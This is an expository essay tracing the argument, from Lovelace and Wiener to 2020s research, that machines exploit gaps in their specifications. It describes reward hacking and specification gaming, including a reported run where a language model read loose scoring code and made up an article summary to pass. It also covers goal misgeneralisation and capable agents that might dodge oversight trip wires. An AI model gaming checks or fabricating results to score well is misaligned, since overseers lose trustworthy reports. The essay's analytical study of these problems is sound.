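# The argument that advanced machines would exceed their designers' foresight

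## What the argument says

Since about 1950, writers have argued in various forms that advanced machines would exceed their designers' foresight. They first made the argument about automation, and later about artificial intelligence. The argument is that a machine that is better than its makers at finding or anticipating outcomes will act on whatever they left out of its instructions, and that they may discover the omission too late to fix it. Much of the current research on the problem goes under the names "specification gaming" and "reward hacking."

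*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes an imaginary cleaning robot whose designers want a clean office and reward it for not seeing any messes. The robot can get full reward by switching off its camera or by covering the mess with something opaque. If the designers instead reward it for each mess it cleans up, it can get more reward by making messes first. In both cases the robot is working properly, but the reward leaves out part of what the designers want.

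*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) describes a small simulation of a cleaning robot on a five-by-five grid with four patches of dirt and a bin. The robot could carry dirt to the bin or put a rug over it, and a sensor counted the cells that did not look dirty. After 500 rounds of training, the robot reached a sensor score of 23 out of 24 but had put no dirt in the bin. This is modest evidence, because Osei built in the flaw on purpose, made covering dirt one of the robot's six possible actions, and used one fixed layout. The result shows that a learning program will exploit such a flaw, but not that it will find one nobody knew about.

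### Terms

A *specification* is the rule, score, reward, test or written instruction that defines what a machine should achieve. *Intent* is what the designers want, including what they never wrote down. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, observes that designers can easily describe some tasks precisely, such as identifying which tiles of a picture contain a traffic light, but that for many others they struggle to express the nuances of their intentions mathematically. They then tend to use a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that stands in for what they want. For example, the number of messes on camera is a proxy for how clean the office is.

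*Optimisation* means searching among possible actions for ones that score highly on the specification. The search need not reach the best possible score. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) applies the word to any search process that tends to move towards higher scores. In *reinforcement learning*, the kind of optimisation behind many of the examples, a program acts by trial and error, receives a number called the *reward*, and shifts towards behaviour that brings more reward over time. Its rule for choosing actions is its *policy*. When nobody can write the reward as a formula, developers can train a second program, a *reward model*, on human judgements to do the scoring. Reward models have gaps too. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a language model that learns to produce long explanations because its reward model associates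 length with quality.

An *unforeseen solution* satisfies the specification in a way the designers did not think of, and it may be very welcome. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) compares two examples. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, made a move in its second game against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016 that surprised human experts and proved pivotal. A robot arm that was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one was rewarded for the height of the red block's underside, so it flipped the red block over. Both programs did what their specifications rewarded, but only AlphaGo's solution served its designers' intent. The term "specification gaming" refers to the bad kind of solution, which satisfies the letter of a specification while defeating its intent. Krakovna and colleagues place unforeseen solutions on a spectrum and admit that they have no objective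 way to tell the desirable ones from the others.

*Reward hacking* is specification gaming in which the specification is the reward or score that developers use in training or testing. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner note in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) that some researchers use the term only for what happens during training, while others apply it to any exploitation of an evaluation. Researchers also differ on how bad the outcome has to be. Skalse and colleagues count a proxy as hackable if it ranks any two policies in the opposite order from the true reward. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) sets a stricter test, in which the proxy must track the true reward under some ordinary way of behaving, and hacking begins only when the true reward falls below what that behaviour achieves. In its traffic example, the ordinary behaviour is typical human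 driving. The stricter test seems closer to what worries people, since the other definition can make a proxy hackable because of two policies that no one would ever run.

*Goodhart's law* is the observation that a measure stops tracking what it stood for once people make it a target. It is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, and Skalse and colleagues trace it to a 1975 work. Amodei and colleagues give the example of a cleaning robot. The robot normally uses more bleach when it cleans more, so a designer might reward it for using bleach. The robot could then pour bleach down the drain, and its bleach use would no longer show how much it had cleaned.

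### The five steps

In these terms the argument runs as follows.

1. Machines find courses of action that their designers did not foresee.
2. A specification that people write in advance omits things they want.
3. The machine pursues the specification, not the omitted intent.
4. The better the machine searches, the more its choices exploit the omissions.
5. People notice, or intervene, too late.

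This is a reconstruction. No early writer gives all five steps in this form, though the mathematician Norbert Wiener gives versions of all but step 4 in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). The word "pursues" in step 3 does not imply that the machine has desires. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues treat behaviour as consistent with a goal if an observer can view it as performing the corresponding task well, whether or not anything inside the system represents that goal. The five steps require only this kind of consistency.

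Surprise alone does no harm, as AlphaGo's move shows, so step 1 is worrying only when combined with step 2's claim that specifications are incomplete. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) observe in *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of 26 surprising cases from machine learning, that designers often leave constraints unstated because they assume a program will go about a task roughly as a person would. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a fuller specification for the Lego task would have required the red block's underside to be high, its top face to be above its underside, and the whole block to line up with the blue one. A designer could easily forget one of these. Amodei and colleagues considered the objection that this is just poor design, and thought it missed the general causes of the problem. For instance, a robot can only check the state of an office through imperfect sensors, however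 competent its designer. Ten years later, Dharna and colleagues report that most experienced developers expect reward functions to have loopholes.

Not every omission matters, though. Skalse and colleagues also use the example of a cleaning robot, in a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen that are equally worth cleaning. If the owner rewards the robot for the attic and the bedroom but forgets the kitchen, it may leave the kitchen dirty, but a plan that scores higher never leaves the house in a worse state than one that scores lower. If the owner rewards it for the attic alone, cleaning only the attic scores 1 and cleaning only the other two rooms scores 0, although two clean rooms are better than one. The problem arises when the things the owner left out together outweigh something the owner included. Nobody disputes that specifications are incomplete, so Step 2 has to mean that the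 omissions are important enough for a machine to do real damage by trading them away.

For a plain reinforcement learner, step 3 is close to true by construction. Training adjusts the policy according to the implemented reward, so an intention left out of the reward does not affect the adjustment. Whether the same holds for a machine that understands what its designers meant is a separate dispute.

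Step 4 is why the argument is about *advanced* machines. Krakovna and colleagues reason that if a specification is slightly wrong, a very good algorithm might find an intricate solution that exploits the flaw, whereas a poor one may never find it and may end up fairly near the intended behaviour. Getting the specification right would then matter more as algorithms improve. This is plausible, but it assumes that the exploit is harder to find than the intended solution, and sometimes it is easier. On Osei's grid, covering dirt takes a single action, which random exploration soon hits upon, while cleaning requires the learner to reach the dirt, pick it up, get to the bin and drop it. A weak learner will therefore find the exploit first. The way exploitation changes with capability has to be measured, and it may well differ from task to task.

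Without step 5, the rest of the argument describes ordinary debugging. Amodei and colleagues thought that in the relatively simple systems of 2016, developers could often correct such failures without much harm. An advertising system with an obviously broken feedback loop, for example, would lose some revenue until its owners replaced it. But Amodei and colleagues also warned that reward hacking can go undetected inside a larger system, and Osei's grid suggests why. Before training anything, Osei wrote two policies by hand, one that always covered dirt and one that always delivered it to the bin, and ran both on 20 random layouts. The covering policy averaged 24.0 on the sensor and the delivering policy 23.9. Anybody who watched only the sensor would have had no reason to step in. Developers need a measure of the real task that is separate from the reward, and they need to check it in time.

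### Two readings of "exceeding foresight"

The phrase "exceeding foresight" can mean two different things. On what might be called the search reading, a machine or a training process tries many possibilities and keeps whatever scores well, including some results nobody expected. No part of the process has to predict anything. Amodei and colleagues cite a genetic algorithm, a program that varies and selects candidate designs over many generations. It was meant to produce a circuit that kept time, but the circuit developed into a radio that picked up the regular emissions of a nearby computer. David Silver, one of AlphaGo's creators, gives a similar account of how Go programs come up with new ideas in an interview that Dharna and colleagues quote. He says the program plays against itself, keeps the strategies that work, and accumulates millions of tiny discoveries.

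On the prediction reading, the machine predicts the consequences of its actions better than people can. Amodei and colleagues describe agents that plan in roughly this way, using a model of their environment to consider which future states a series of actions may lead to. In a mild example, Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues gave language models a batch of data-entry tasks in which one task description was an empty file. In one run Claude Sonnet 3.7, an Anthropic model from 2025, opened the file with the scoring code, which checked only the format of the answers, and then made up a summary of an article that did not exist. Before it acted, the model had information about what would score well, which the genetic algorithm did not. But it hardly out-predicted its testers, who had built the trap and told it in the prompt that the check was loose.

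Evidence for the search reading may not support the prediction reading. The radio circuit supports step 1, since its makers did not expect it, but it provides very little evidence about machines that foresee consequences. The readings also differ at step 5. Amodei and colleagues suggest that developers could plant trip wires, deliberate weak points that raise an alarm when an agent exploits them, but they add that a sufficiently capable agent might recognize a trip wire and avoid it. A blind search has to trigger a trip wire before it can learn to avoid it, whereas a machine that predicts well might never trigger it, so its developers would get no warning.

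### Faulty specification and faulty learning

A machine can also go wrong by learning the wrong thing from a sound specification. Researchers call this *goal misgeneralisation* when the machine remains competent but pursues an unintended goal. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, lists specification gaming and goal misgeneralisation as the two possible sources of misalignment. The five-step argument concerns only faulty specifications.

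Shah and colleagues give a clear case of faulty learning. An agent in a simulated three-dimensional world had to visit coloured spheres in a particular order, and earned reward only for the correct order. During training, it learned to follow an expert bot that knew the order. The researchers then swapped in a bot that always took a wrong order. The agent followed that one too, steering capably round the obstacles and collecting repeated penalties, although it could observe its own reward. It scored terribly by its designers' own specification, so it was not exploiting a loophole, unlike a robot that scores well with its camera off.

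*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) offers a practical way to tell the two failures apart. Each of its test environments gives the agent a reward and also has a performance measure, hidden from the agent, that captures what the designers want. If the two differ, the environment poses a specification problem. If they agree and the agent still does badly, the problem is in what it learned.

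*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) discusses an agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin but learned to go to the end of the level, because the two usually went together in training. The paper adds that an imperfect specification and bad generalisation can occur in the same system. Whether the coin case involves a flawed specification depends on how the term is defined. Krakovna and colleagues use "task specification" broadly enough to include the training environment, so in their sense a set of levels that keeps the coin at the end is itself a flaw in the specification. In the narrower sense of a rule, score or instruction, the reward for the coin was correct and the learning failed. The narrower sense is better for judging the argument, because in the broad sense almost any failure could count as an omission and step 2 could never turn out false.

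Researchers can test steps 2 and 4 theoretically, by working out under stated assumptions when an omission does harm and whether further optimisation makes the harm worse. They can test steps 3 and 4 experimentally, by keeping a flawed specification fixed and varying the system's capability. For steps 1 and 5, they can use reported cases to check whether a solution surprised its designers and when the designers found out. Reported cases can't show how often such surprises happen, because people mostly write up the cases that surprised them.

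## Early game-playing programs and whether a machine can outdo its designer

Ada Lovelace denied step 1 of the argument about a century before there were computers to test it on. Her *Notes by the Translator* (1843) discuss the Analytical Engine, a mechanical general-purpose computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. In a passage that *Ada Lovelace* (2012) reprints, she warned against exaggerated ideas of its powers. She wrote that the engine "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do only what people knew how to order it to do.

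The mathematician Alan Turing answered Ada Lovelace's objection in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). The version he thought most worth answering was that a machine can never take us by surprise. He wrote that machines often surprised him, largely because he hadn't calculated carefully enough what they would do. He expected critics to say that the surprise came from a creative act of his own and was no credit to the machine. He thought the objection rested on the false assumption that anyone who knows a fact also knows everything that follows from it.

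A designer who knows every line of a program may still not know what it will do, and that is enough for Step 1, whoever deserves the credit. But Turing's surprises are weak evidence, since he could have avoided many of them by taking more care. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, offered a stronger case the same year in *To Beat a Computer at Chess, Prevent It from Learning* (1950). He thought a chess machine might well defeat its programmer, though the programmer could easily weaken it by changing the program. He also thought its main weakness was that it would not learn from its mistakes.

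### Ashby's chess player

In *Can a Mechanical Chess-Player Outplay Its Designer?* (1952), the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby asked whether a machine could "outplay" its designer, by which he meant win through better strategy rather than by examining more moves. *Brains, Intelligence, Creativity, and Genius*, from a later collection of Ashby's papers, links his question to the "argument from design" for the existence of God. That argument rests on the premise, taken as self-evident, that a machine cannot show more design than its designer put into it.

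Suppose a designer can see three moves ahead, and limits the machine to three moves as well. To beat him regularly, the machine has to judge positions better than he does. Ashby argues that this is possible because the machine need not get all its judgement from the designer, as a sceptic might assume. The designer can connect it to a source of random variation, which will sooner or later produce ways of playing that he would never have thought of. Most of them will be bad, but he doesn't need to know which. The machine can try them in play, keep the ones that win and drop the ones that lose, so the extra design comes from its experience of the games. The designer has to supply the rules and a test of who has won, which he can do however badly he plays.

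Ashby quantified this in *Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier*, a later paper in the same collection. He argued that new ideas are easy to generate. If the collisions of molecules in a cubic centimetre of air are read as a binary code, they spell out a given 13-symbol equation more than a hundred thousand times a second. Selection is scarce, but people can amplify it by choosing something that will do further choosing for them. Someone who decides which of two plumbers to call makes a one-bit selection. The secretary who then finds that plumber's number among 50,000 others in the directory makes a 15.6-bit selection.

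Ashby had also built a machine on this principle, the homeostat. Its four boxes of components acted on one another, and its task was to keep four needles steady at their central positions. Whenever it failed, it changed its own settings, drawing on about 300,000 combinations from a table of random numbers, until the needles settled. The task was trivial compared with chess, but the machine found solutions that Ashby had not picked out or foreseen in detail.

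Ashby presented the chess player in 1952 at one of the Macy conferences, a series of meetings on cybernetics. Julian Bigelow, an engineer who had worked with Norbert Wiener, and Jerome Wiesner, an electrical engineer at MIT, objected that randomness adds no information and that analysis and strategy cannot be separated.

In Ashby's scheme, the information about chess comes from the results of games. A random source contains no such information and cannot improve anyone's play on its own, but this objection does not refute him. The machine doesn't even need randomness, because it could try the possibilities in a fixed order. The objection does show how little information the machine gets. A result that is either a win or a loss carries at most one bit, however many moves the game took, and doesn't show which moves were good.

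Ashby recognized that the search might take too long. He imagined a board with ten men on each side and about six moves for each man. A machine that checked a million possibilities a second would need nearly a billion billion years to find the best next two moves by trying everything. He hoped that many problems could be split into parts. If a problem has a thousand components with a hundred possible values each, and a machine can settle each component separately, it needs only 100,000 trials. Chess is a poor candidate for this method. Ashby himself called it an unusually discontinuous game, in which moving a rook by one square can sharply change the value of a position. His argument shows that a machine could in principle outplay its designer, but not that anyone could build one that would do it in a reasonable time.

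### Samuel's checkers program

Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, had a program playing checkers in 1952 and a version that learned in 1955. He described the work in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959).

To choose a move, the program worked through its possible moves, the opponent's possible replies, and so on. It usually looked at least three moves ahead, and went further where captures were pending, up to a limit of 20. Since it could seldom search to the end of the game, it scored the positions where it stopped using a weighted sum of features of the board, such as its lead in pieces or its control of the centre. It then worked backwards from these scores, choosing the highest-scoring branch at each of its own turns and assuming the opponent would choose the lowest-scoring branch at theirs. A move normally took about 30 seconds.

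Samuel tried two ways of making the program learn. The simpler one was rote learning, in which the program stored positions from earlier play along with the scores it had worked out for them. When a three-move look-ahead ended at a stored position, the stored score already took account of three further moves, so the program was in effect looking six moves ahead. With about 53,000 positions stored, it played very good openings and recognized most won and lost endings well in advance, but its middle game hardly improved. Samuel rated the program a better-than-average novice.

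Rote learning also exposed a gap in the scoring. Two kings nearly always beat one, so in that ending every available move led to a position the program had stored as a win, and it had no basis for choosing the moves that would finish the game. Samuel solved this by slightly reducing the magnitude of a score for each move between the current position and the one scored, so that the program favored quick wins and slow losses. He reported that several early attempts at learning had failed for lack of this "sense of direction".

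His other method, which he called learning by generalization, changed the formula itself. Samuel supplied a list of 38 features in addition to the lead in pieces. The program used 16 of them at a time, kept the other 22 in reserve, and played against itself as two players called Alpha and Beta. The learning worked like this:

1. At each turn, Alpha compared the score it had given the position at its previous turn with the score it now obtained by looking ahead from the current position.
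2. If the newer score was higher, the features that had counted in its favour had probably had too little weight. If the newer score was lower, they had probably had too much. Alpha kept a running record of how well each feature agreed with these corrections and set the weights from that record.
3. A feature that repeatedly had the weakest record went to the back of the reserve list, and the feature at the front replaced it.
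4. Beta kept the same formula throughout a game. If Alpha won, Beta took over Alpha's formula. If Alpha lost too often, usually three times, the program cut its leading weight to zero, in case the learning had got stuck.

In a first series of 28 games, Alpha won 16 and lost 12. It played extremely poorly at first, but by the end people were calling it a better-than-average player. Some fairly good amateurs who played it in the second half of the series found it "tricky but beatable". The learning was unstable, with at least 20 different features holding the largest weight at one time or another. Samuel found that when an opponent played badly, the program often treated its own evaluation as mistaken. He made it correct itself less drastically when a position turned out better than predicted, and had it bring in new features less often. In the next 28 games, Alpha won 18, lost four and drew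 six, although a programming error during part of that series makes the two sets of results hard to compare.

Samuel's main claim was that a computer could learn, in 8 or 10 hours of playing time, to play better checkers than the person who wrote its program. The sample games in his paper are between Alpha and Beta, two versions of the program, so readers have to take his word that it outplayed him. Wiener later remarked that the program beat Samuel until Samuel learned more about checkers, which suggests that the margin was not large.

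Later accounts have inflated the program's strength. The IEEE Computer Society's *Arthur Lee Samuel*, a short biography, describes a win over the Connecticut state champion, the fourth-ranked player in the country. According to *Arthur Samuel's Legacy*, the opponent, Robert Nealey, did not win the state title until four years after the game, and he played in none of the premier events. Samuel himself reported in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* (1967) that a much improved version still couldn't outplay checkers masters.

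Step 1 doesn't require a program to beat masters, but later programs did. A backgammon program had beaten the world champion by the time the collection of Ashby's papers went to press, and AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016. The games researcher Schaeffer calls temporal-difference learning the direct descendant of Samuel's work. In this method, a program uses later estimates to correct earlier ones.

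### What Samuel fixed and what the program found

Samuel fixed the rules, the method of looking ahead and the list of features. He also decided that a king was worth one and a half ordinary pieces, and that having more pieces than the opponent was good. He withheld standard openings and other human advice. The program worked out which features to use, how much weight to give each, and whether each counted for or against a player.

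After 42 games of the second series, four of the program's five most heavily weighted features were combinations of two simpler ones, such as mobility together with control of the centre. Samuel had put twelve such combinations on the list of features without knowing what they were worth. The program never learned to play in a conventional style. Its openings tended to be weak, but it developed a good middle game, which rote learning had failed to produce. It could not invent features, and Samuel knew of no satisfactory way to make it do so. Its only originality was in choosing and weighting features he had already thought of, but that was enough to produce play he could not have written down in advance.

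The program also helps settle the dispute about analysis and strategy. Samuel explained that it learned by trying to make its score for the current position match the score that looking ahead would give. He observed that a perfect scoring formula would be equivalent to always looking ahead to the end of the game. The program's judgement was therefore a summary of past calculation, much as Bigelow and Wiesner's objection implied, which weakens Ashby's distinction between outplaying and out-calculating. But this does not support Lovelace's side, because Samuel could not do all that calculation in his head and so could not have foreseen where it would lead.

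### Learning as a remedy for the unforeseen

Some researchers of the period wanted machines to learn because designers cannot foresee every case. The historian Aaron Mendon-Plasek documents this in *Irreducible worlds of inexhaustible meaning* (2023), a study of early work on pattern recognition. In handwriting, for example, the letter A takes many forms, and the same mark may be an O in one place and a zero in another. The physicist Donald MacKay compared two ways for a machine to recognize triangles. It could check shapes against an ideal template, which might work badly for cases nobody had anticipated, or it could build its own descriptions through experience. Oliver Selfridge argued in 1955 that a program which learned what was significant might make good decisions even if its programmer understood them poorly. He hoped such programs would develop actions their creators had not anticipated.

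Anthony Oettinger, a young American visiting Cambridge, tried a simple version in 1952. His program took in a number and returned another, and a person then signalled approval or disapproval, which changed how it responded the next time. Nobody specified a task for it. Random fluctuations led to mistakes, which Oettinger valued because they gave the trainer a chance to teach it something new. The results were slight, and he admitted in a letter that he had hoped for better.

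For these researchers, step 1 solved part of the problem in step 2. If nobody can write complete instructions for a task, a machine that finds its own way of doing it is very useful. But this kind of learning fills gaps in the instructions about *how* to do the task, and a trainer's approval can have gaps too. Andrew and Kathleen Booth, who built early computers in London, compared such learning in their 1953 textbook to training a dog by reward and punishment. Mendon-Plasek notes that the learner in such a case remains unaware of the trainer's objectives, so it doesn't learn anything the trainer never rewards.

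### Winning as the goal

Checkers could not reveal this problem, because Samuel wanted the program to win and the rules fully define a win. Any winning line of play, however strange, gave him what he wanted. The program's success is therefore good evidence for step 1 but provides almost no evidence about steps 2 to 5.

Samuel did see that the scoring could go wrong. If he had reversed the sign of the piece lead, the program would have learned to play better and better "give-away" checkers, in which the aim is to lose one's pieces. He therefore treated that sign as part of the task's definition and did not let the program change it. He described a subtler danger in a footnote. The program learned by making its present scores agree with its later ones, and a formula that only counted the squares on the board would achieve perfect agreement, since that number never changes. It would also be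 useless for choosing moves. Keeping the piece lead in the formula ruled this out. Samuel had foreseen a possible case of reward hacking and prevented it, which was easier in a game where he knew a reliable indicator of progress.

Ashby had much larger tasks in mind, where nobody has such a sign. In his paper on amplifying intelligence, he imagined asking a machine to find a stable organisation of society with fewer than 100,000 people unemployed, fewer than ten violent crimes a week and a minimum family income of £500 a year. A permanent curfew might help to meet the crime target, and nothing in the request rules it out. Ashby remarked that how much selecting people do themselves depends on what other conditions they might have named but did not. He made this remark while explaining how to measure selection, and went straight on to discuss how one might build the machine.

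## Norbert Wiener's warning and Arthur Samuel's refutation

Norbert Wiener was a professor of mathematics at MIT and had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. In December 1959, a few months after Arthur Samuel published an account of his checkers program, Wiener cited the program as evidence that people could lose control of machines that learn. Samuel replied in print that a machine has no intentions except those that come from its programmer.

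### Warnings before 1960

The fear that machines would rule people was nearly a century old by then. The English writer Samuel Butler predicted in the 1860s that machines would out-evolve humanity, and used the idea in his novel *Erewhon* (1872).

Wiener was more worried about machines that obey. In 1949 Lester Markel, the Sunday editor of *The New York Times*, asked him for an article on "the ultimate machine age", and Wiener wrote *The Machine Age*. Gizmodo's *The Lost 1949 Essay That Predicted the Computerized World* reprints a passage in which he wrote that machines "will do what we ask them to do", as opposed to what people ought to ask. According to Pessimists Archive's *The Original AI Doomer*, he drew a similar lesson from stories about genies, that people who can have whatever they wish for will probably use that power stupidly. Markel turned down two drafts and then suggested combining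 them, but Wiener refused. The article remained unpublished in the MIT archives until a scholar found it in 2012.

Wiener did publish the image of the genie a year later, in *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950). The book lists some simple truths that children learn from fairy tales, including that anyone who finds a djinnee in a bottle had better leave it there.

### The 1960 paper

Wiener delivered *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* as a lecture in Chicago on 27 December 1959, and *Science* published it on 6 May 1960. He began with the popular belief that "nothing can come out of the machine which has not been put into it". People often inferred from this that a machine must always remain under human control, so that someone could intervene at any time and change what it was doing. Wiener rejected both ideas. He argued that machines "can and do transcend some of the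 limitations of their designers", and that this can make them both effective and dangerous.

Wiener claimed only that machines can exceed some of their designers' limitations. He granted that people may eventually be able to understand any machine they build, but understanding it could take much longer than the machine takes to act, perhaps years or generations longer. This can happen even if the machine is no more intelligent than its makers, as long as it is faster and more precise at its task. Wiener compared this to driving a car, where the driver may hit a wall before he can react to what he sees. Criticism of a machine may likewise be correct but come too late to be useful.

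Nobody can play chess or checkers by working out every line to the end, and Wiener doubted that this would be the best policy against an opponent who also had limits. His example was Admiral Nelson, who beat the continental navies by acting boldly on what he knew of their inexperience. If Nelson had assumed that they would fight perfectly, he would have faced a long and indecisive conflict. A learning machine also uses the record of past games. Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours such machines were clearly better at checkers than the person who had programmed them. He concluded that they had escaped from the programmer's "completely effective control".

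That conclusion doesn't follow from a game of checkers. Samuel could no longer foresee the program's moves, which is step 1, but he could still switch the computer off or rewrite the program whenever he liked. Wiener needed a further argument to show that being unable to predict a machine leads to being unable to stop it.

His next example was nuclear war. He thought it quite likely that governments would use learning machines to decide when to launch nuclear weapons. Such a machine couldn't learn from experience, because humanity probably wouldn't survive enough nuclear wars to train it. It would have to learn from a war game, and somebody would have to write the rules for winning. If those rules didn't match what the country really wanted, Wiener thought, the machine would probably find a policy that won a "nominal victory on points" while sacrificing everything the country cared about,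 even national survival.

This is a clear early account of specification gaming, and it covers steps 2 and 3. The machine does exactly what the rules of the game reward, but the rules don't account for what happens to the country. Wiener did not point to any actual machine of this kind.

Wiener then compared machines to slaves. An owner wants a slave to be both intelligent and subservient, he argued, but complete intelligence and complete subservience do not go together. He supposed that a Greek philosopher enslaved by a less intelligent Roman must often have dominated his master. As machines operate at a "higher and higher psychological level", he wrote, the catastrophe that Butler foresaw comes nearer.

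This is the weakest part of the paper. The philosopher has purposes of his own, and Wiener gave no reason to think that a machine would have any. The war-game machine doesn't need them, because the danger comes from how faithfully it follows its rules. Wiener also then said that the brain was far better than any machine in the higher areas of logic. He expected the brain to remain superior above some level for a long time, although that level might keep rising. So his warning did not depend on machines being more intelligent than people.

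### Why people might intervene too late

Wiener's main concern was feedback. To prevent a disaster, people need a way to change what the machine is doing and need to know when to use it. He compared a person without that information to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles may be sound but who can't stand up because he can't sense his body's position. Similarly, the owner of a fast machine may have a working off switch but not find out until too late that he should have used it. Wiener added that automatic programming makes this worse, because designers no longer follow many of the stages by which a machine reaches its conclusions.

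Wiener gave the example of a bottle factory that its owner has programmed for maximum productivity. It makes so many unsaleable bottles that the owner may be bankrupt before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. The factory is neither intelligent nor very fast by human standards, and the owner could have avoided ruin by looking in his warehouse once a month. The example shows that a literal instruction can be expensive when nobody checks the results, but it doesn't show that people would be unable to check.

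In the "Sorcerer's Apprentice", which Wiener knew from Goethe's poem, a boy uses a spell to make a broom carry water while his master is away. He sees the water rising and knows he needs to stop the broom, but he doesn't know the words that would stop it. Wiener pointed out that even if the words had been somewhere in his master's library, the boy might have drowned before finding them. The factory owner's problem was different, because he could have stopped production but didn't know that he needed to.

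In W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", a father receives a talisman that grants three wishes, and he wishes for £200. Soon afterwards, an official from the factory where his son works comes to tell him that the machinery has killed his son and that the company is offering £200 in consolation. The father then wishes for his son to come back, and the son's ghost knocks at the door. The last wish is for the ghost to go away.

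Wiener took such tales to show that magic is literal-minded, but not all of them fit. He also cited the story of the fisherman and the genie from the *Arabian Nights*, in which the danger comes from malice, since the genie has vowed to kill whoever frees him. The monkey's paw isn't merely literal-minded either. As Wiener retold the story in *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964), a holy man had enchanted it to prove the folly of defying fate, so it was meant to make people suffer. There are many ways to obtain £200, and few of them involve the death of a son. A machine that was merely indifferent to the son would not pick one of those unless it scored better in some way, such as being quicker or using fewer resources. Wiener needed something like step 4 to explain why a machine would tend to choose harmful methods, and the 1960 paper does not provide it. The broom is a better comparison, because it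 has no malice and does harm by carrying on with what the boy told it to do.

Wiener then drew the lesson in a sentence that is often misquoted. It concerns machines with which "we cannot efficiently interfere once we have started" them, because they act so fast and irrevocably that people lack the data to intervene before the action is complete. Wiener wrote that people who use such a machine need to be certain that the purpose they give it is "the purpose which we really desire", rather than a "colorful imitation" of it.

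The first half of Wiener's sentence limits his advice to machines whose purpose people will have no chance to correct. An imperfect specification would be tolerable if somebody could notice the trouble and fix it in time. Wiener's case therefore rests mainly on step 5. This makes it more modest than the fear of a superhuman machine, and easier to defend, because a machine can be too fast for its owner without being cleverer than he is. However, the warning does not apply where people can stop the machine in time and know when they should.

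At the end of the paper, Wiener wrote that science develops so slowly that an individual scientist sees only a small part of it and must use his imagination to judge where it is leading. He thought it naive to assume that rushing to use their new powers would always make people better off.

### Samuel's refutation

Samuel's refutation appeared in *Science* on 16 September 1960. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* gives its central claims. "A machine is not a genie, it does not work by magic", Samuel wrote, and it has no will. Apart from the occasional malfunction, nothing comes out of it that has not been put in. Any intentions it seems to have are either the programmer's own, specified in advance, or "subsidiary intentions derived from these" by rules the programmer also specified. A machine can't act until someone has told it how to proceed. Samuel argued that anyone who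 believes otherwise must believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion.

Samuel's denial that machines have a will is a good answer to Butler. It also answers Wiener's comparisons with slaves and with the genie who has vowed to kill, since slaves and the genie have purposes of their own. But Wiener had already denied that machines have a will. In his 1952 paper "The Future of Automatic Machinery", he wrote that the dangers of the machine were not those of an independent will but "merely those of a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings". Samuel (1981) quoted this passage in comments on the paper and said that the conclusion was still valid. Wiener's examples of the war game and the bottle factory don't depend on machines having a will.

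Samuel's claim that nothing comes out which has not been put in is nearly word for word the belief Wiener had rejected at the start of his paper. Everything a program does may follow from its instructions and inputs, but the programmer need not know in advance what it will do, as Samuel's own program had shown. Wiener made this reply in *God and Golem, Inc.* He accepted that the designer had built in the machine's unexpected intelligence "in one sense", but said this did not mean the designer had foreseen all of its new habits, since he could then easily have defeated it.

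Samuel's reply allows for subsidiary intentions, which a machine derives from its designers' instructions by rules that they supplied. Suppose that the designers of a war game tell a machine to win on points, and the machine works out that it can do so by sacrificing its own cities. On Samuel's account, the sacrifice is a subsidiary intention, and the machine has added no purpose of its own. But the designers do not want their cities destroyed, and they may not have realised that their instruction could lead to this. Samuel's description is accurate, but it also describes the danger that Wiener had in mind, because a machine can derive an aim from someone's instructions that the person would not approve of.

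For example, if Samuel's checkers program had settled on the useless formula that only counted the squares on the board, that choice would have been derived from his instructions in the sense he meant. Samuel prevented this because he had thought of it in advance, but Wiener was worried about cases that nobody had thought of.

Samuel therefore concedes steps 2 and 3, or at least gives no reason to doubt them. His reply doesn't affect step 5 either, because people can discover a derived intention too late just as easily as any other intention.

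Samuel's reply is more useful on two practical matters. If a machine's intentions all come from people, then people are responsible for what it does. Wiener agreed, and complained that some people liked machines because they could pass responsibility for a dangerous decision to a device with a "presumed objectivity". Samuel was also right that the programs of 1960 could act only in ways that somebody had provided for. The checkers program could choose a strange move, but it could only choose moves. A war machine could launch missiles only if someone had connected it to them. This limits the harm a machine can do, but it provides no protection once people connect it.

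### Errors of foresight

Wiener developed the argument in *God and Golem, Inc.*, a short book on cybernetics and religion. He wrote that a machine built to pursue goals "will not necessarily seek our goals unless we design it for that purpose". He added that the designer must foresee every step of the process, whereas people in ordinary life look ahead to a certain point and then think again as new difficulties come up. He expected automation to increase the "penalties for errors of foresight" enormously.

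Requiring designers to foresee every step is too strict as a general rule. The owner of a bottle factory can run it for a week, see what happens and change the program. This works because, as Wiener himself explained, people normally get what they want by comparing their progress with what they expected, and they can turn back if something has gone wrong. The danger arises under the condition he set in 1960, when the feedback is inside a machine that nobody can inspect until it has reached its goal.

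The book also contains something close to step 4, which was missing from the earlier paper. Wiener wrote that a partial and inadequate view of human purposes had done relatively little harm in the past because technical limitations stopped people from acting on it very effectively. As engineers become better at achieving purposes, he argued, they must also become better at formulating them. This differs a little from the claim that a better search exploits more omissions, though both lead to the same worry. Wiener's point was that a more powerful machine can do more harm with the wrong purpose, even if it never discovers an ingenious loophole.

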